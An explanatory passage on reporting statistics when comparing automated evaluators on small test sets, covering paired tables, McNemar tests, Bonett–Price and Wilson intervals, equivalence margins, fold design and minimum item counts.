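2. The full paired table. Accuracies of 75% and 65% on 40 items could come from any split of the discordant items between 4–0 and 14–10, and the exact p-value could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.54.
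3. The interval for the difference and the name of its method.
4. The number of evaluators, prompts and pass marks the team tried, including the ones it abandoned, and the exact version of each judge.
5. For a fitted evaluator, the number of folds and repeats, the random seed, what the developer refitted in each round, and any correction to the standard error. Fixing the seed in advance stops a developer from choosing the most favourable shuffle. Items from the same document should stay in the same fold, because otherwise the fitting items can reveal something about the test items.
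6. Who labelled the items, how many people labelled each one, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements.
7. A file with one row per item, containing its source document, each person's label, each evaluator's verdict and its fold.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) also recommends stating the aggregation unit, meaning whether each data point is an item, a document or a whole system. A correlation over 12 systems and one over 40 items can look alike in a table but support different claims.

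The main result for A and B fits in two sentences: "A was right on 30 of 40 items and B on 26 (both on 22, only A on 8, only B on 4, neither on 6). A's lead was 10 percentage points (95% Bonett–Price interval −8 to +27; exact McNemar p = 0.39)."

The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises keeping part of a test set private, since published questions can end up in the training data of later models. A team can follow this advice and still release item-level results, because the file needs only item numbers, labels and verdicts. Permission to share the data can be harder to get later. Arawjo requested the data behind some published papers' tests on raw judge scores, but ethics constraints prevented the researchers from sharing it. A team that plans the release before labelling starts can include it in the ethics application.

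### How to read a non-significant result

The p-value of 0.39 doesn't show that A and B are equally good, because the interval allows A to be 27 points better. To claim that two evaluators are equivalent, a researcher chooses a margin, say 10 points, and checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, because each end rules out a large gap in one direction at the 5% level.

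The table shows 90% Bonett–Price intervals for several splits of the discordant items on a 40-item set.

| Discordant items (A–B) | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | −5.5 to +5.5 | yes |
| 1–1 | −7.8 to +7.8 | yes |
| 2–2 | −9.6 to +9.6 | yes |
| 3–3 | −11.1 to +11.1 | no |
| 6–6 | −14.7 to +14.7 | no |
| 8–4 | −4.9 to +24.0 | no |

With 12 discordant items, even a perfect tie doesn't establish equivalence. Two equally good evaluators that agree on 90% of items would pass the equivalence test only about 23% of the time with 40 items. If they agree on 70%, as A and B do, they would need about 260 items for an 80% chance of passing, slightly more than the 233 needed to detect a true gap of 10 points.

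Many decisions depend on only one end of the interval. Suppose A is cheaper than B, and the team decided before the test to switch to A unless it might be more than 10 points worse. The lower end of the 95% interval is −8, so the team can switch even though the difference is not significant. If B were cheaper, the same data would not justify choosing it, because B might be 27 points worse.

### The argument over p-values

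Arawjo prioritizes intervals over p-values, citing well-known problems with how researchers interpret p-values. A p-value also doesn't show the size of the gap between two systems, and on small sets it can depend on a single label. With 12 discordant items, for example, changing one gold label can turn a significant 10–2 split into a non-significant 9–3 split.

Dropping p-values has drawbacks too. Bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow on small sets, so a researcher who used one instead of the exact McNemar test would make more false claims. Intervals don't prevent yes-or-no thinking either, since many readers only check whether they include zero.

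Arawjo's software still prints p-values because many journals and researchers expect them, but users can turn them off. A p-value does little harm if the interval and the discordant counts are printed next to it.

### Refusing statistics below a floor

The main argument for a minimum number of items, such as the 15 in Arawjo's software, is that people tend to trust a number once software has printed it. Arawjo's simulations also suggest that controlling false positives without losing power is hardest at around 15 items. Yauney and colleagues got unreliable rankings with 25 questions, which might justify a higher minimum. But the models they ranked were often close in accuracy, and a minimum number of items can't account for the size of the gap.

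A fixed minimum number of items can also exclude clear results. If eight of 10 items are discordant and A wins all eight, the exact test gives p = 0.008. Sherburn's eight tasks would also fall below the minimum, although they were enough to separate the best model from the human expert. A set of 15 items with three discordant ones would meet the minimum, although no split of three could be significant.

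Limiting what researchers claim from very small datasets would be more useful than limiting which statistics they compute. On fewer than 15 items, a researcher could report the counts and an interval but not claim that one system is better unless an exact test supports it. If software blocks the interval for an evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 items, the developer will probably report only 90%. The Wilson interval, 60% to 98%, is a much better guide to what those 10 items show.
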